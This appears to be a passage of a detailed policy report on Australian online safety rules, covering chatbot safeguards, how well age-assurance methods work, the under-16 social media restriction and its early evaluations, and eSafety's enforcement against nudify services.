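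Testing was also uneven. All four companies said they did some red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Character.AI and Chai said they did this for all their models in use, but Nomi and Chub AI tested only some of theirs. Chub AI made no changes in response to its tests.

The inquiry therefore provides good evidence that basic safeguards were missing, but it cannot show how often children came across harmful material. The answers also do not prove that a company broke the law. To establish a breach, eSafety would need to compare them with a specific duty that applied at the time. The Age-Restricted Material Code for chatbots did not apply then, because it started more than five months after the reporting period ended.

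### What will replace the Expectations?

The September draft of the duty of care would replace the Expectations and introduce new transparency reporting duties, as Mallesons notes. Part 12A of the draft covers these reports and makes publication compulsory. The Senate committee's November report lists transparency measures among the bill's main proposals, so they were still in the bill shortly before it passed. It is not yet confirmed whether the final Act keeps the draft's details, such as who must report and how much they may withhold.

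Until the new system starts, eSafety can keep issuing notices under the Expectations, and companies must answer them.

Regular reports could fix some of the weaknesses of the companion inquiry, which covered four companies for three months. If companies had to answer the same questions each year, outsiders could see whether a service was improving. But eSafety can already order regular reports and publish summaries of them, so the benefit depends on what companies must disclose. The share of conversations checked and the failure rate of the filters would be more useful than the share of models with a filter. Outsiders would still have to trust the companies' figures unless eSafety or independent researchers could check them.

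## How can a service tell a user's age, and how well does it work?

A service can ask users their age, check a document or bank record, estimate age from a face, infer it from behaviour, ask a parent, or accept proof from an earlier check. Documents are the most reliable but reveal the most personal information. Face scans reveal less, but they are often wrong about people within two or three years of the legal age, who are the most important users to check.

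### The methods, step by step

With self-declaration, the user types a birth date or ticks a box. Neither the Age-Restricted Material Codes nor the under-16 rule accepts this alone, although eSafety says in its *Submission on draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) that it may be a reasonable first step on social media if stronger measures back it up. In practice, platforms still rely heavily on it. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers opened 50 social media accounts in 2026 with a declared age of 16, and nine of ten platforms never asked for proof.

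In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driver's licence, and software reads the date of birth. The software may also compare the photo on the document with a live selfie, to stop a child from using a parent's licence.

The codes also allow credit card checks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A valid card usually belongs to an adult, but the check doesn't show that the adult is the one using the chatbot. A bank or mobile phone company can also confirm a customer's age from its own records.

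A face scan has four steps, which the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) sets out:

1. The user takes a selfie or live image.
2. A model trained on faces of known age analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure.
3. The system compares its estimate with a threshold and gives the service a result such as "over 18: yes".
4. The provider deletes the image.

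Unlike facial recognition, age estimation does not try to identify the person. Some providers run the model on the user's phone, so the image never leaves the phone.

Age inference uses a person's behaviour and records instead of their face or an identity document. For example, an account that someone has used for 20 years probably belongs to an adult.

With parental confirmation, a parent states the child's age or sets up the child's account. The Age Check Certification Scheme gives parental controls a low confidence rating and does not count them as a verifiable source. Some systems also make the parent prove their identity.

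A reusable age token lets people avoid repeating these checks. After one check, the provider issues a digital credential showing, for instance, that the user is over 18, which the user can present to other services. Some tokens work only on one device. The Age Check Certification Scheme considers document checks suitable for issuing reusable tokens, but not face estimates, because current tokens do not consistently record the estimate's confidence level or when the scan took place.

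| Method | What the service learns | What others may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Whatever the user types | Nothing |
| Identity document | An age result or birth date if another firm does the check; otherwise the whole document | The checking firm sees the name, photo and birth date |
| Card or bank check | That the card is valid, or an age result | The card company or bank may learn which service asked |
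| Face estimate | An age result | The checking firm sees the face, unless the scan runs on the user's device |
| Inference from behaviour | A likely age, drawn from data it often already holds | Usually nothing, if the service does the analysis itself |
| Parental confirmation | The child's age, and often who the parent is | The parent learns that the child uses the service |
| Reusable token | That the user passed an earlier check | The issuer may learn where the user presents it, depending on the design |

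### How chatbot providers predict age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The system looks at the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old the account is. If it predicts that an eligible user may be under 18, it switches the account to a version for teenagers, which may reduce content such as sexual or violent roleplay.

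An adult whose age the system gets wrong can prove it through Persona, an outside firm, with a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age prediction. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once the user has verified their age, so some users can choose between verifying once with Persona and letting OpenAI keep analysing how they use the chatbot.

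The system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Decoder summarised in March 2026. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million children. The system has also put adults in the teenage version, and some objected to giving up more privacy to get out, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

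It is difficult to tell a user's age from conversation alone. "The maths exam is on Friday" could come from a pupil, a teacher or a worried parent. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to tie each clue to the person typing and quote the words it relies on. The researchers tested it on artificial Chinese dialogues in which nobody stated an age. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed minors and false alarms, was 6.37 percentage points higher than the score from simply asking a model from the same family.

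When there was too little evidence to tell a speaker's age, the system put the speaker in the same category as adults. This works for a benchmark, but a chatbot that did the same would give quiet or guarded children the adult version.

Careful writing can also mislead a model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six models assign a 17-year-old's answer to one of three authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. The weaker models mostly chose the 28-year-old, and the researchers suspect that they took formal, hedged phrasing as a sign of an older writer. The counts cover one answer by one teenager, so they don't measure how often models misjudge teenagers in general.

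### The government's trial

The Australian Government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial to test whether such methods could work in Australia. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, published the results in August 2025.

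Thirteen vendors took part in the age estimation tests. Most of the roughly 28,000 face scans came from school students, and the rest from "mystery shoppers", volunteers who tried the systems as ordinary users would. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. The table below pools six providers and shows how often their systems accepted people of each age as 16 or over:

| True age | Accepted as 16 or over |
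|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 19 | 94% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 99% |

These systems barely distinguished 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, whereas a perfect system would reject every 15-year-old and accept every 16-year-old. They also seem to overestimate ages, because fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed if errors had been equally likely in either direction.

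The Age Check Certification Scheme left out two providers that did consistently badly at this threshold, which made the pooled figures better. But some providers did better than the pooled figures suggest. Yoti's average error, for example, was under two years for ages 13 to 20. The published text and table also give different numbers in places. For example, the share of 16-year-olds wrongly rejected is 8.5% in the text but 13.9% in the table.

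The usual remedy is a buffer around the minimum age. A service with a minimum age of 18 might accept anyone who looks at least 21, reject anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for other proof. The Age Check Certification Scheme says errors become negligible two or three years on either side of the threshold. In the table, that is roughly true of adults but not of children, since more than a third of 13-year-olds passed as 16.

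### Skin tone, sex and the trial's conclusions

Average errors in estimating age were 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for those with the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged these differences acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline for spotting discrimination, because the average error for people with the darkest skin was only 11% above the average of the three groups.

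This test does not measure whether the system lets a user through, which is what matters most to that user. Two groups can have the same average error even if the system overestimates ages in one and underestimates them in the other. The Age Check Certification Scheme acknowledged that acceptance rates by skin tone needed further study, and in the same document noted more false acceptances among people with darker skin. It also found that some systems were less accurate for women and girls near the age thresholds, but its main tables do not break the results down by sex.

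The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial had reported no consistent evidence of worse results for First Nations users, but it also reported that its samples were too small, so its finding is little reassurance.

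Critics also objected to the wider conclusions. The government said the trial had found age assurance effective in protecting young people. Electronic Frontiers Australia replied in *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* that the phrase "private, efficient and effective" described an aspiration and was not true of every method. The group's representative had resigned from the trial's advisory board that month. The Free Speech Union of Australia complained that the trial team had appointed the only peer reviewer.

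The peer review complaint is a reason to check the figures, but it does not show that they are wrong. The error rates are a better basis for criticism. The figures support the claim that companies can deploy face scans quickly and on ordinary phones, but they do not support relying on one scan to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The Age Check Certification Scheme itself called it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect an exact cut-off.

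### Newer measurements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face estimation software on large sets of official photographs. In one of its measures, Challenge 25, a person must look at least 25 to pass as an adult. In May 2026 the German company Dermalog had the best result, with software that wrongly passed 1.7% of under-age people, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Onfido's software, included in the same update, wrongly treated 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men as too young.

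These results are better than the trial's, but the conditions were different. NIST (2026) uses visa and immigration photos, police mugshots and border webcam images, not selfies that teenagers take at home while trying to look older.

An age-estimation model can also have a low average error and still make many mistakes at the threshold. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports a model that was wrong by 2.94 years on average but rejected 21.4% of eligible people when the minimum age was 60. A company that advertises a small average error has therefore not shown how accurately its system classifies 17-year-olds.

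### An example with 1,000 users

Suppose a chatbot uses face scans to decide which of its 1,000 users may see adult material. Of these users, 100 are children, with 25 at each age from 14 to 17, and 900 are adults, with 30 at each age from 18 to 47.

The trial's tables by age cover thresholds of 13 and 16 but not 18. The example therefore assumes that errors depend on how far someone's age is from the threshold, so a 17-year-old passes as 18 as often as a 15-year-old passed as 16, which was 73% of the time. On this assumption, the scan admits about 49 children: 18 of the 17-year-olds, 15 of the 16-year-olds, 10 of the 15-year-olds and 6 of the 14-year-olds.

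The same method gives the number of adults whom the scan wrongly flags and the service then asks for more proof. Raising the required estimate from 18 to 21 changes both totals:

| Estimated age needed to pass | Children admitted, out of 100 | Adults challenged, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 49 | 21 |
| 21 | 25 | 59 |

The higher threshold keeps out 24 more children and inconveniences nearly 40 more adults. Many of those adults are 18, 19 or 20 and are likely to face the same challenge on every service that uses the same buffer.

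With Dermalog's 1.7% error rate and a threshold of 25, only about two of the children would get in, but the service would have to challenge most of the 210 adults aged 18 to 24. This result depends on better software and official photographs as well as a higher threshold, so it shows what might be possible rather than what a typical chatbot would achieve.

At the 12% error rate reported for ChatGPT, 12 of the 100 children would get the adult version. OpenAI's public explanation of the system does not include an error rate for adults, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system is accurate or simply treats many adults as teenagers.

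A buffer can still protect privacy better than checking everyone's documents. With the threshold at 21, the service would ask 134 people for more proof (75 children and 59 adults) instead of all 1,000. However, 25 children would pass the scan without being asked for more proof.

### Ways round the checks

Error rates for honest users understate how often age checks fail, because some children will try to deceive the system. They may try to look older, borrow someone's identity document or take over an account that an adult has already verified. Attackers can also present a fake or recorded face to the camera. Many providers test for this, but even a strong scanner does little if a flaw in the website lets users bypass it.

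*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined age checks on adult websites in several European countries. It found that no method tested reliably withstood a realistic attempt at evasion, that websites often introduced simple ways round checks that might otherwise have worked, and that people could pass verified access on to others.

For social media, eSafety recommends a "waterfall" of checks. A service starts with one method, uses another if the result is uncertain, and keeps checking for signs that the user is younger than they claimed. This can catch a child who has bought an adult's account, but it raises privacy concerns because the service keeps collecting evidence about users' ages.

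### The privacy debate

The Privacy Act 1988 generally allows organisations to collect personal information only when they reasonably need it for their work. Section 63F of the Online Safety Act sets a stricter rule for the under-16 social media restriction. It limits how platforms can use information collected to comply with the restriction and requires them to destroy it afterwards. The Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, enforces this rule. This stricter rule does not cover a standalone chatbot that checks ages only because of the codes, so the chatbot's users depend on the general rules in the Privacy Act.

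A Children's Online Privacy Code would add protections. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner has consulted on a draft and must register a final code by 10 December 2026, but registration was still unconfirmed on 5 December. The draft covers social media, messaging and designated internet services, which include most standalone chatbots.

By default, the draft would let services collect a child's personal information only when "strictly necessary". In some cases, they would also have to take reasonable steps to find out a user's age before collecting other information. This is awkward because a service would have to learn something about everyone in order to collect less about children. It could also be a problem for age prediction, since a system that needs weeks of conversations to estimate a user's age cannot do so at sign-up.

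In its July 2026 submission, eSafety supported the code but asked for several clarifications:

- "Strictly necessary" should include information for safety tools, such as software that detects adults grooming children.
- Services should be able to use 16 as the age for consent. Otherwise they may have to apply three thresholds: 15 under the draft, 16 for social media accounts and 18 for adult material.
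- Services should be able to reuse the result of an earlier age check where appropriate, to avoid collecting the same information again.

There is a good case for reusing an age-check result, because a person needs only one document check for ten services that accept it. But this depends on the token's design. If the issuer can see every service where a person presents the token, it ends up with a record of their visits to adult sites and companion apps.

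Age-check providers argue that their methods already reveal little. Most providers in the trial that estimated age from faces said they deleted images after use, and some never received them. *Position* (2026) argues that age estimation models "do not process biometric data", a category that often has extra legal protection. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) treats the data as biometric and warns that compulsory age checks would encourage companies to analyse people's bodies.

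Where the image goes probably matters more to users than the label. A scan on the user's own phone leaves no central collection of faces to steal, but when a company receives the image, the user has to trust it to delete the file. The trial offers limited evidence about deletion because it compares providers' statements about their data practices with their own privacy policies, which can show that a company is consistent but not that it deletes images.

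There is also a risk that companies that fear an investigation will keep data from individual checks to protect themselves, even though eSafety does not expect them to. The trial found "concerning evidence" that some providers were over-anticipating what regulators would want, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Report Tests Digital Age Checks in Australia*.

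## What has the under-16 social media restriction done, and does it reach AI?

Since 10 December 2025, certain platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from having accounts. They have removed or restricted millions of accounts, but about seven in ten children who had an account before the rule took effect still had one after three or four months. Measures of children's wellbeing had not changed by then. The rule does not apply to standalone chatbots, because it covers services that connect people with each other.

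The rule is binding now, and the September draft of the duty of care would leave it in place.

### Which platforms count

The 2024 bill set three main conditions, which Fraser and Griffiths list:

- A significant purpose of the service is to enable online social interaction between two or more users.
- Users can link to, or interact with, other users.
- Users can post material.

In March 2026 the communications minister added a condition aimed at addictive design. The under-16 restriction covers a platform only if it also recommends material using information about the user, or offers logged-in users certain features, such as an endless feed.

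eSafety thinks ten large platforms meet the test: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The March condition did not change its view, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update. But eSafety has no power to declare that a platform counts. Each company must assess itself, and a court decides any dispute unless the minister has made a rule about that service. Several smaller services, including Bluesky and Yubo, have told eSafety that they believe the rule applies to them.

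The government planned from the start to exempt messaging apps, online games, and services mainly for health or education. Before the restriction began, the minister made rules excluding certain types of service.

The restriction applies to accounts and not to viewing, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

### Why the duty falls on platforms

Children who keep an account face no penalty, and neither do their parents. This makes practical sense because the platform controls sign-up and holds the data that might reveal a user's age. Penalising children could also stop them from reporting abuse. Even without penalties, people eSafety consulted feared that bullied children would keep quiet to avoid losing their accounts, so eSafety does not tell platforms that a complainant is under 16.

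The law does not list the "reasonable steps" a platform must take. eSafety considers everything the platform has done, in light of how its service works and what is technically feasible, and a court makes the final decision. To prove a breach, eSafety must show that the platform's systems and processes were inadequate, and finding some 13-year-olds on the platform is not enough.

Under its guidance, an adequate system should, for example, stop users who once said they were 14 from simply changing their age to 16, give parents an easy way to report a child's account, and let people appeal if it wrongly blocks them.

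### What the platforms did

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March 2026 they had blocked at least 300,000 more. Meta said the restriction affected 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). In August it had reported more than 750,000, so either its removals sped up or Meta counted different things in the two totals.

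These figures are a poor measure of how many children left social media. eSafety's survey estimates imply that Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17, so the first 4.7 million accounts come to nearly two per child, even counting 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the rule does not cover. Many children had several accounts, and some of those accounts were inactive.

The March compliance update was much less flattering to the platforms. eSafety reported four main problems:

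- At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age.
- Some allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, when good practice is no more than five.
- Some made it hard to report a child. One example was requiring a parent to provide a lawyer's letter.
- Most did not use outside age checks at or near sign-up, so a child could often open an account by typing a false birth date.

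The first two problems make each other worse. Face scans pass many 14-year-olds as 16 or over, so a 14-year-old who can keep trying has a good chance of passing eventually.

eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by the middle of 2026. In October the minister, Anika Wells, said the Commissioner was preparing Federal Court cases against all five. None had been filed by 20 October, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reported. The platforms say they are complying.

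### How many under-16s still have accounts?

eSafety has run two surveys, one of parents and one of children. The second appears in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report from a two-year evaluation that eSafety designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. University researchers have published two smaller studies, which the news agency Xinhua summarised in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) and *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

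| Study | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety's parent survey | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, surveyed once in January and February 2026 | Children with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety's evaluation | The same 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed just before or around the start date and again in March and April 2026 | Children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%; children using a restricted platform fell from 85.9% to 81.5% |
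| University of Newcastle, in the *British Medical Journal* | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, followed from before the restriction to three months after | More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms |
| James Cook and Deakin universities, in *JAMA Pediatrics* | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, surveyed in July 2026 and compared with a group surveyed in February 2024 | 105 had kept or created an account; 57 had lost one |

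eSafety's evaluation is the best guide to how many accounts disappeared, because it asked the same children twice. The parent survey shows a larger fall, but it relied on parents' knowledge of their children's accounts, and that knowledge seems to have got worse. In the evaluation, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

About 13% of the children in the evaluation went from having an account to having none, but most of them still used at least one restricted platform without their own account. Only 3% had stopped using the restricted platforms altogether, at least for the four weeks before the second survey.

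Most of the children who kept accounts did so with little effort. When eSafety asked why they still had one, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% said their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Fewer said they had help from a parent (11%) or used a VPN (7%).

Around two-thirds of participants in the Newcastle study had encountered some kind of age check, which seems to conflict with this. But the study counted being asked to state one's age as a check, and that is easy to get past. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account.

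### What has changed for children?

eSafety's evaluation asked children the same questions about sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing before and after the restriction. None of the answers changed significantly. Time with friends and family, sport and the arts stayed much the same too. Children did more homework, but this may be because the first survey took place near the end of the school year.

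This is weak evidence about whether leaving social media is good for children, because only 3% of the 803 children, about 24, stopped using restricted platforms. Even if all 24 had become much happier, the group's average would hardly have changed. The evaluation tested the law as platforms had applied it by April, and they had not applied it very thoroughly.

It also has no comparison group of children unaffected by the law. The Newcastle study comes closer to having one, since it included 16- and 17-year-olds. Daily social media use rose among those over 16, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds. This pattern is consistent with the law having a small effect, though older teenagers may differ from younger ones for other reasons.

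Children's own impressions of the law are a separate kind of evidence:

| Effect on the child | Expected before the restriction | Reported three months after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 65% |
| Negative | 44% | 20% |
| Positive | 19% | 12% |

Some of those who reported harm found it harder to communicate or felt less connected. Others felt safer or under less pressure to be online. Teachers told eSafety that some students seemed relieved to be off social media, while others celebrated having kept their accounts. These reports help readers understand children's experiences, but they cannot establish the size of the effects.

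eSafety also saw no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying or intimate images involving under-16s' accounts on these platforms in January and February 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. Complaints are an imperfect measure, since most abuse probably goes unreported.

The clearest change was in what children thought about their peers' social media use. The share who said most kids their age use it fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Actual use fell much less, so these changes may be due more to publicity about the law than to children losing their accounts.

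### The High Court challenge

Reddit and a libertarian advocacy group have challenged the law in the High Court, Australia's highest court. At a hearing on 3 November 2026, Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but the High Court has long held that the Constitution implies a freedom to communicate about politics. A law can limit this freedom only for a legitimate purpose and in a proportionate way.

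Reddit also argues that it is not a social media site, according to TechSpot's *Reddit tells Australian court it isn't a social media site* (2026). This argument looks difficult, because social interaction only has to be a significant purpose of the service, and Reddit consists largely of people posting and replying to each other. Winning on the definition would exempt only Reddit and perhaps some similar sites, whereas a constitutional win could end the restriction for everyone. No judgment is on record as of early December 2026.

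A class action against Meta over alleged harm to children is a separate case (de Guzman, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*, October 2026).

### The bill to strengthen enforcement

The government announced tougher enforcement on 29 June 2026. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that the government's bill would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and let eSafety demand evidence of what platforms had done to keep under-16s out. eSafety could also demand documents from third parties, such as age-check firms and app stores.

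The power over third parties may matter more than the penalty. If a platform says it limits users to five face scans, the firm that runs the scans may have records showing whether that is true.

The House passed the bill on 1 July, but senators held it up, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, condemned the delay (ABC News, *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August. In October, Wells said that the Commissioner "has more powers" and was using them to prepare her cases. That suggests the bill had become law, but neither a Senate vote nor royal assent is confirmed. Until one is, A$49.5 million is the safer figure to use.

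### The case for and against the restriction

The best argument for the restriction is that individual families cannot easily keep their children off social media on their own. A 13-year-old whose parents do so may be left out of a group whose other members all use it. A common age limit could remove this pressure, and early signs suggest it has begun to. In eSafety's evaluation, the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%, but the share who worried that their child would be left out did not change. About two-thirds of parents supported the restriction both before and after it began.

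The evidence that social media harms children is less certain. One Australian study that followed children over time linked more frequent use to more symptoms of depression, but could not show which caused which. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that social media amplifies many harms more than it causes them, and did not recommend a minimum age. More than 140 researchers called a ban "too blunt an instrument".

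The main objection is that some children rely on social media for support or information they can't get at home. A gay teenager in a small town might know other gay teenagers only through an online group. That teenager can still find some information without logging in, but can't talk to anyone in the group. In 2024 eSafety itself warned that restrictions could cut young people off from "critical support". It also feared that children who kept using social media in secret would be less likely to ask an adult for help, and that others would move to less safe services.

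The first of these fears remains largely untested. eSafety's early survey was too small to report separately on LGBTIQ+ children, children with disability or those in remote areas, the groups most likely to lose support. A stable average for the whole sample therefore doesn't show how these children fared. However, teachers said the problems they had feared for vulnerable children over the summer did not appear.

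The fall in parents' awareness fits the warning about secrecy, although parents may have assumed that the law was working. There is less evidence that children moved to riskier services. By March, eSafety had found no significant migration to platforms that ignored the rule, and it thought this was because children's friends were not on those platforms.

Weak enforcement worsens the balance of benefits and harms, because some children lose a source of support while most of their friends stay online. This is a reason to either enforce the rule properly or drop it, and the evidence so far does not show which would be better.

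### Why chatbots fall outside

A conversation with a chatbot involves only one user, so it is not "social interaction between two or more users". A 12-year-old can therefore have an account with a general assistant or a companion app without the provider breaching the minimum age rule. The Age-Restricted Material Codes still apply to the service, but they govern what a child can generate and do not set a minimum age for accounts.

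A companion app could come under the rule if it added social features, such as letting users publish their characters, comment on other people's and scroll through an endless feed of them. If social interaction became a significant purpose of the app, it would have to keep under-16s from having accounts.

The under-16 restriction affects AI assistants inside restricted platforms mostly by limiting who can log in. A child who loses an Instagram account also loses any assistant that only account holders can use. But the rule does not restrict the assistant itself, so the company can offer the same model to the same child through a separate chatbot or an exempt messaging app. Where one account opens several services, eSafety accepts that a company may block only the restricted ones. A child could lose access to a video platform but keep using the company's chatbot with the same login.

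Children who get past the age check also keep access to the platform's AI assistant. If the assistant is a companion feature, the codes require the platform to protect under-18s from sexual and self-harm material, so passing as 16 should not give a child access to that material.

### Have children moved to chatbots?

There is no good evidence that the restriction has led children to use AI chatbots more. In eSafety's evaluation, children used messaging and online games more often after the restriction (daily messaging rose from 41% to 52%), but how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions did not change significantly.

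This was an early test, and a shift was unlikely because most children with social media accounts still had them and so had little reason to look for a substitute. The question also combined homework help with companionship, so the overall figure might not change if some children began confiding in a chatbot while others used one less for school. eSafety scheduled further surveys for the middle and end of 2026, which will be more informative if platforms have removed more accounts by then.

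### Should there be an age limit for AI companions?

In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution, which has no legal force, calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents agree. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, advised the same year that nobody under 18 should use companion apps. Australia's Parliament did not go as far as a ban in its November 2026 amendment on companion chatbots.

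The minister might be able to set an age limit for AI chatbots without a new Act. Under the 2024 bill, she could make a rule naming any "electronic service" as age-restricted if she was satisfied that this was reasonably necessary to minimise harm to under-16s. She would first have to seek eSafety's advice, and Parliament could strike the rule down. A company could argue that the power does not cover chatbots, because the stated purpose of that part of the law is to reduce harm from "certain kinds of social media platforms".

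An age limit would address a child's attachment to an AI companion that never says anything explicit, which content filters miss. But it would be hard to decide which services the limit should cover. Most children who turn to AI for companionship or personal advice use general assistants, so a limit on companion apps alone would not affect most of that use. Extending the limit to general assistants would take away a tool that children use for schoolwork.

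## What happens when an AI service breaks the rules?

eSafety usually starts with a warning or an order and goes to court if the company does not respond. The maximum penalty for one breach of the industry rules is now A$54.6 million for a company, up from A$49.5 million before July 2026. Most of the AI cases that eSafety has announced concern "nudify" services, and their operators blocked Australian users or added age checks before any case reached a court.

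### The powers, from mildest to most severe

A complaint can be about one item, such as a fake nude photo of a classmate, or about a company that is not following a code or standard. eSafety can also investigate on its own initiative and demand documents. Its main powers are:

| Power | What it does | When eSafety can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal notice | Orders a service, a host or the person who posted an item to take it down | When an item meets the test in one of the complaint schemes |
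| Formal warning | Tells a company that it has broken a rule | After a breach of a code or standard |
| Direction to comply | Orders a company to follow a code | After a breach of a code |
| Enforceable undertaking | Records a company's promise to comply, which a court can enforce | If the company agrees |
| Injunction | A court orders the company to do something or stop doing it | After a breach of a standard, or of a direction |
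| Infringement notice | Asks for a set payment without a court case | After an alleged breach of a penalty provision |
| Civil penalty | A court orders the company to pay | After a breach of a standard, or of a direction |
| Order to stop a service | The Federal Court makes a provider withdraw its service from Australia | After at least two breaches of penalty provisions in 12 months, if the service is a significant risk to community safety |

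eSafety does not have to work through these in order. It can sue over a serious breach of a standard without giving a warning first.

Removal notices work fairly well for sexual images. eSafety reports a success rate of up to 98% in removing image-based abuse, which includes deepfakes. The notices are less useful against other fakes. The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that eSafety told a parliamentary inquiry it may be unable to remove a face swap, fake dance video or cruel meme unless it meets the threshold for one of eSafety's schemes.

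### How the maximum penalty is calculated

Australian laws usually state penalties in "penalty units", so that Parliament can raise them all at once by changing the value of a unit. For breaching a standard, or a direction to follow a code, the maximum is 30,000 units for an individual and five times as much for a company:

- **Until 30 June 2026:** 30,000 × A$330 = A$9.9 million for an individual, and five times that is A$49.5 million for a company.
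- **From 1 July 2026:** 30,000 × A$364 = A$10.92 million for an individual, and A$54.6 million for a company.

The new value of a penalty unit comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). The old value still applies to conduct before July, according to *Penalty unit increase 1 July 2026*, a notice from CBD, a federal building energy program. The increase also raises the maximum penalty for breaching the under-16 social media rule, which is also 150,000 units for a company.

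These are limits for a single contravention, and a court can impose far less. According to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026), the digital duty of care will later introduce fines of up to 5% of global revenue and a right for users to sue.

### Why a code breach usually needs a direction first

The Act sets a penalty for ignoring a direction to follow a code, but none for breaking the code itself. A company whose image generator made child abuse images would breach eSafety's standard and could face a penalty straight away. If the generator instead let children make pornography without an age check, the company would breach a code, and could face a penalty only if it ignored a direction from eSafety to comply.

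The extra step exists because much of a code's wording is general, and eSafety can use a direction to specify what it thinks the company must fix. The company can also ask the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders government decisions, to review the direction. But a company that has ignored a code for months can avoid a penalty by complying once eSafety notices, which gives a small operator little reason to act early.

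### The "nudify" services

On 8 September 2025 eSafety (2025) announced that it had given a UK-based company a formal warning for breaching an industry standard. The company ran two of the world's most-visited websites for making fake nude images, which together drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. Australian school students had used them to make explicit images of their classmates. The sites advertised undressing "any girl" and had an option for "schoolgirl" images.

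By late November the company had blocked Australians from three services, as Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) reported. The services later returned under a new owner, with compulsory age checks and what eSafety called "additional safety measures".

Age checks make it harder for a 14-year-old to create a fake nude of a classmate, but they don't stop an adult from uploading a picture of a child. So the new owner still needs filters that meet the standard. eSafety has not said what filters the relaunched services use or whether it has tested them.

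The next case was eSafety's first direction to comply under the Age-Restricted Material Codes. In May 2026 eSafety (2026) gave an Argentina-based provider 14 days to keep children off its nudify service, which in March was getting nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. eSafety had contacted the provider soon after the code took effect and received no reply.

Earlier contact had failed, but the direction led the service and two associated ones to stop letting Australians log in, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. Their landing pages stayed up with the content blurred, and the operators said the services would remain offline until they had age checks. Early in June, eSafety directed another service to comply, and its operator promised to do so within three weeks.

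eSafety counted seven services that had left or taken steps to comply by then, and eight by October. It described them as the most widely used in Australia. It has not named any of them, to avoid advertising them, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a block is still working.

eSafety probably chose the age-check code for the later cases because a breach is easy to prove. Anyone can see that a website does not check ages, but showing that it fails to prevent child abuse images takes evidence of what people have made with it. The drawback is that a service can satisfy the code by checking ages and then go on making fake nudes of women for its adult customers.

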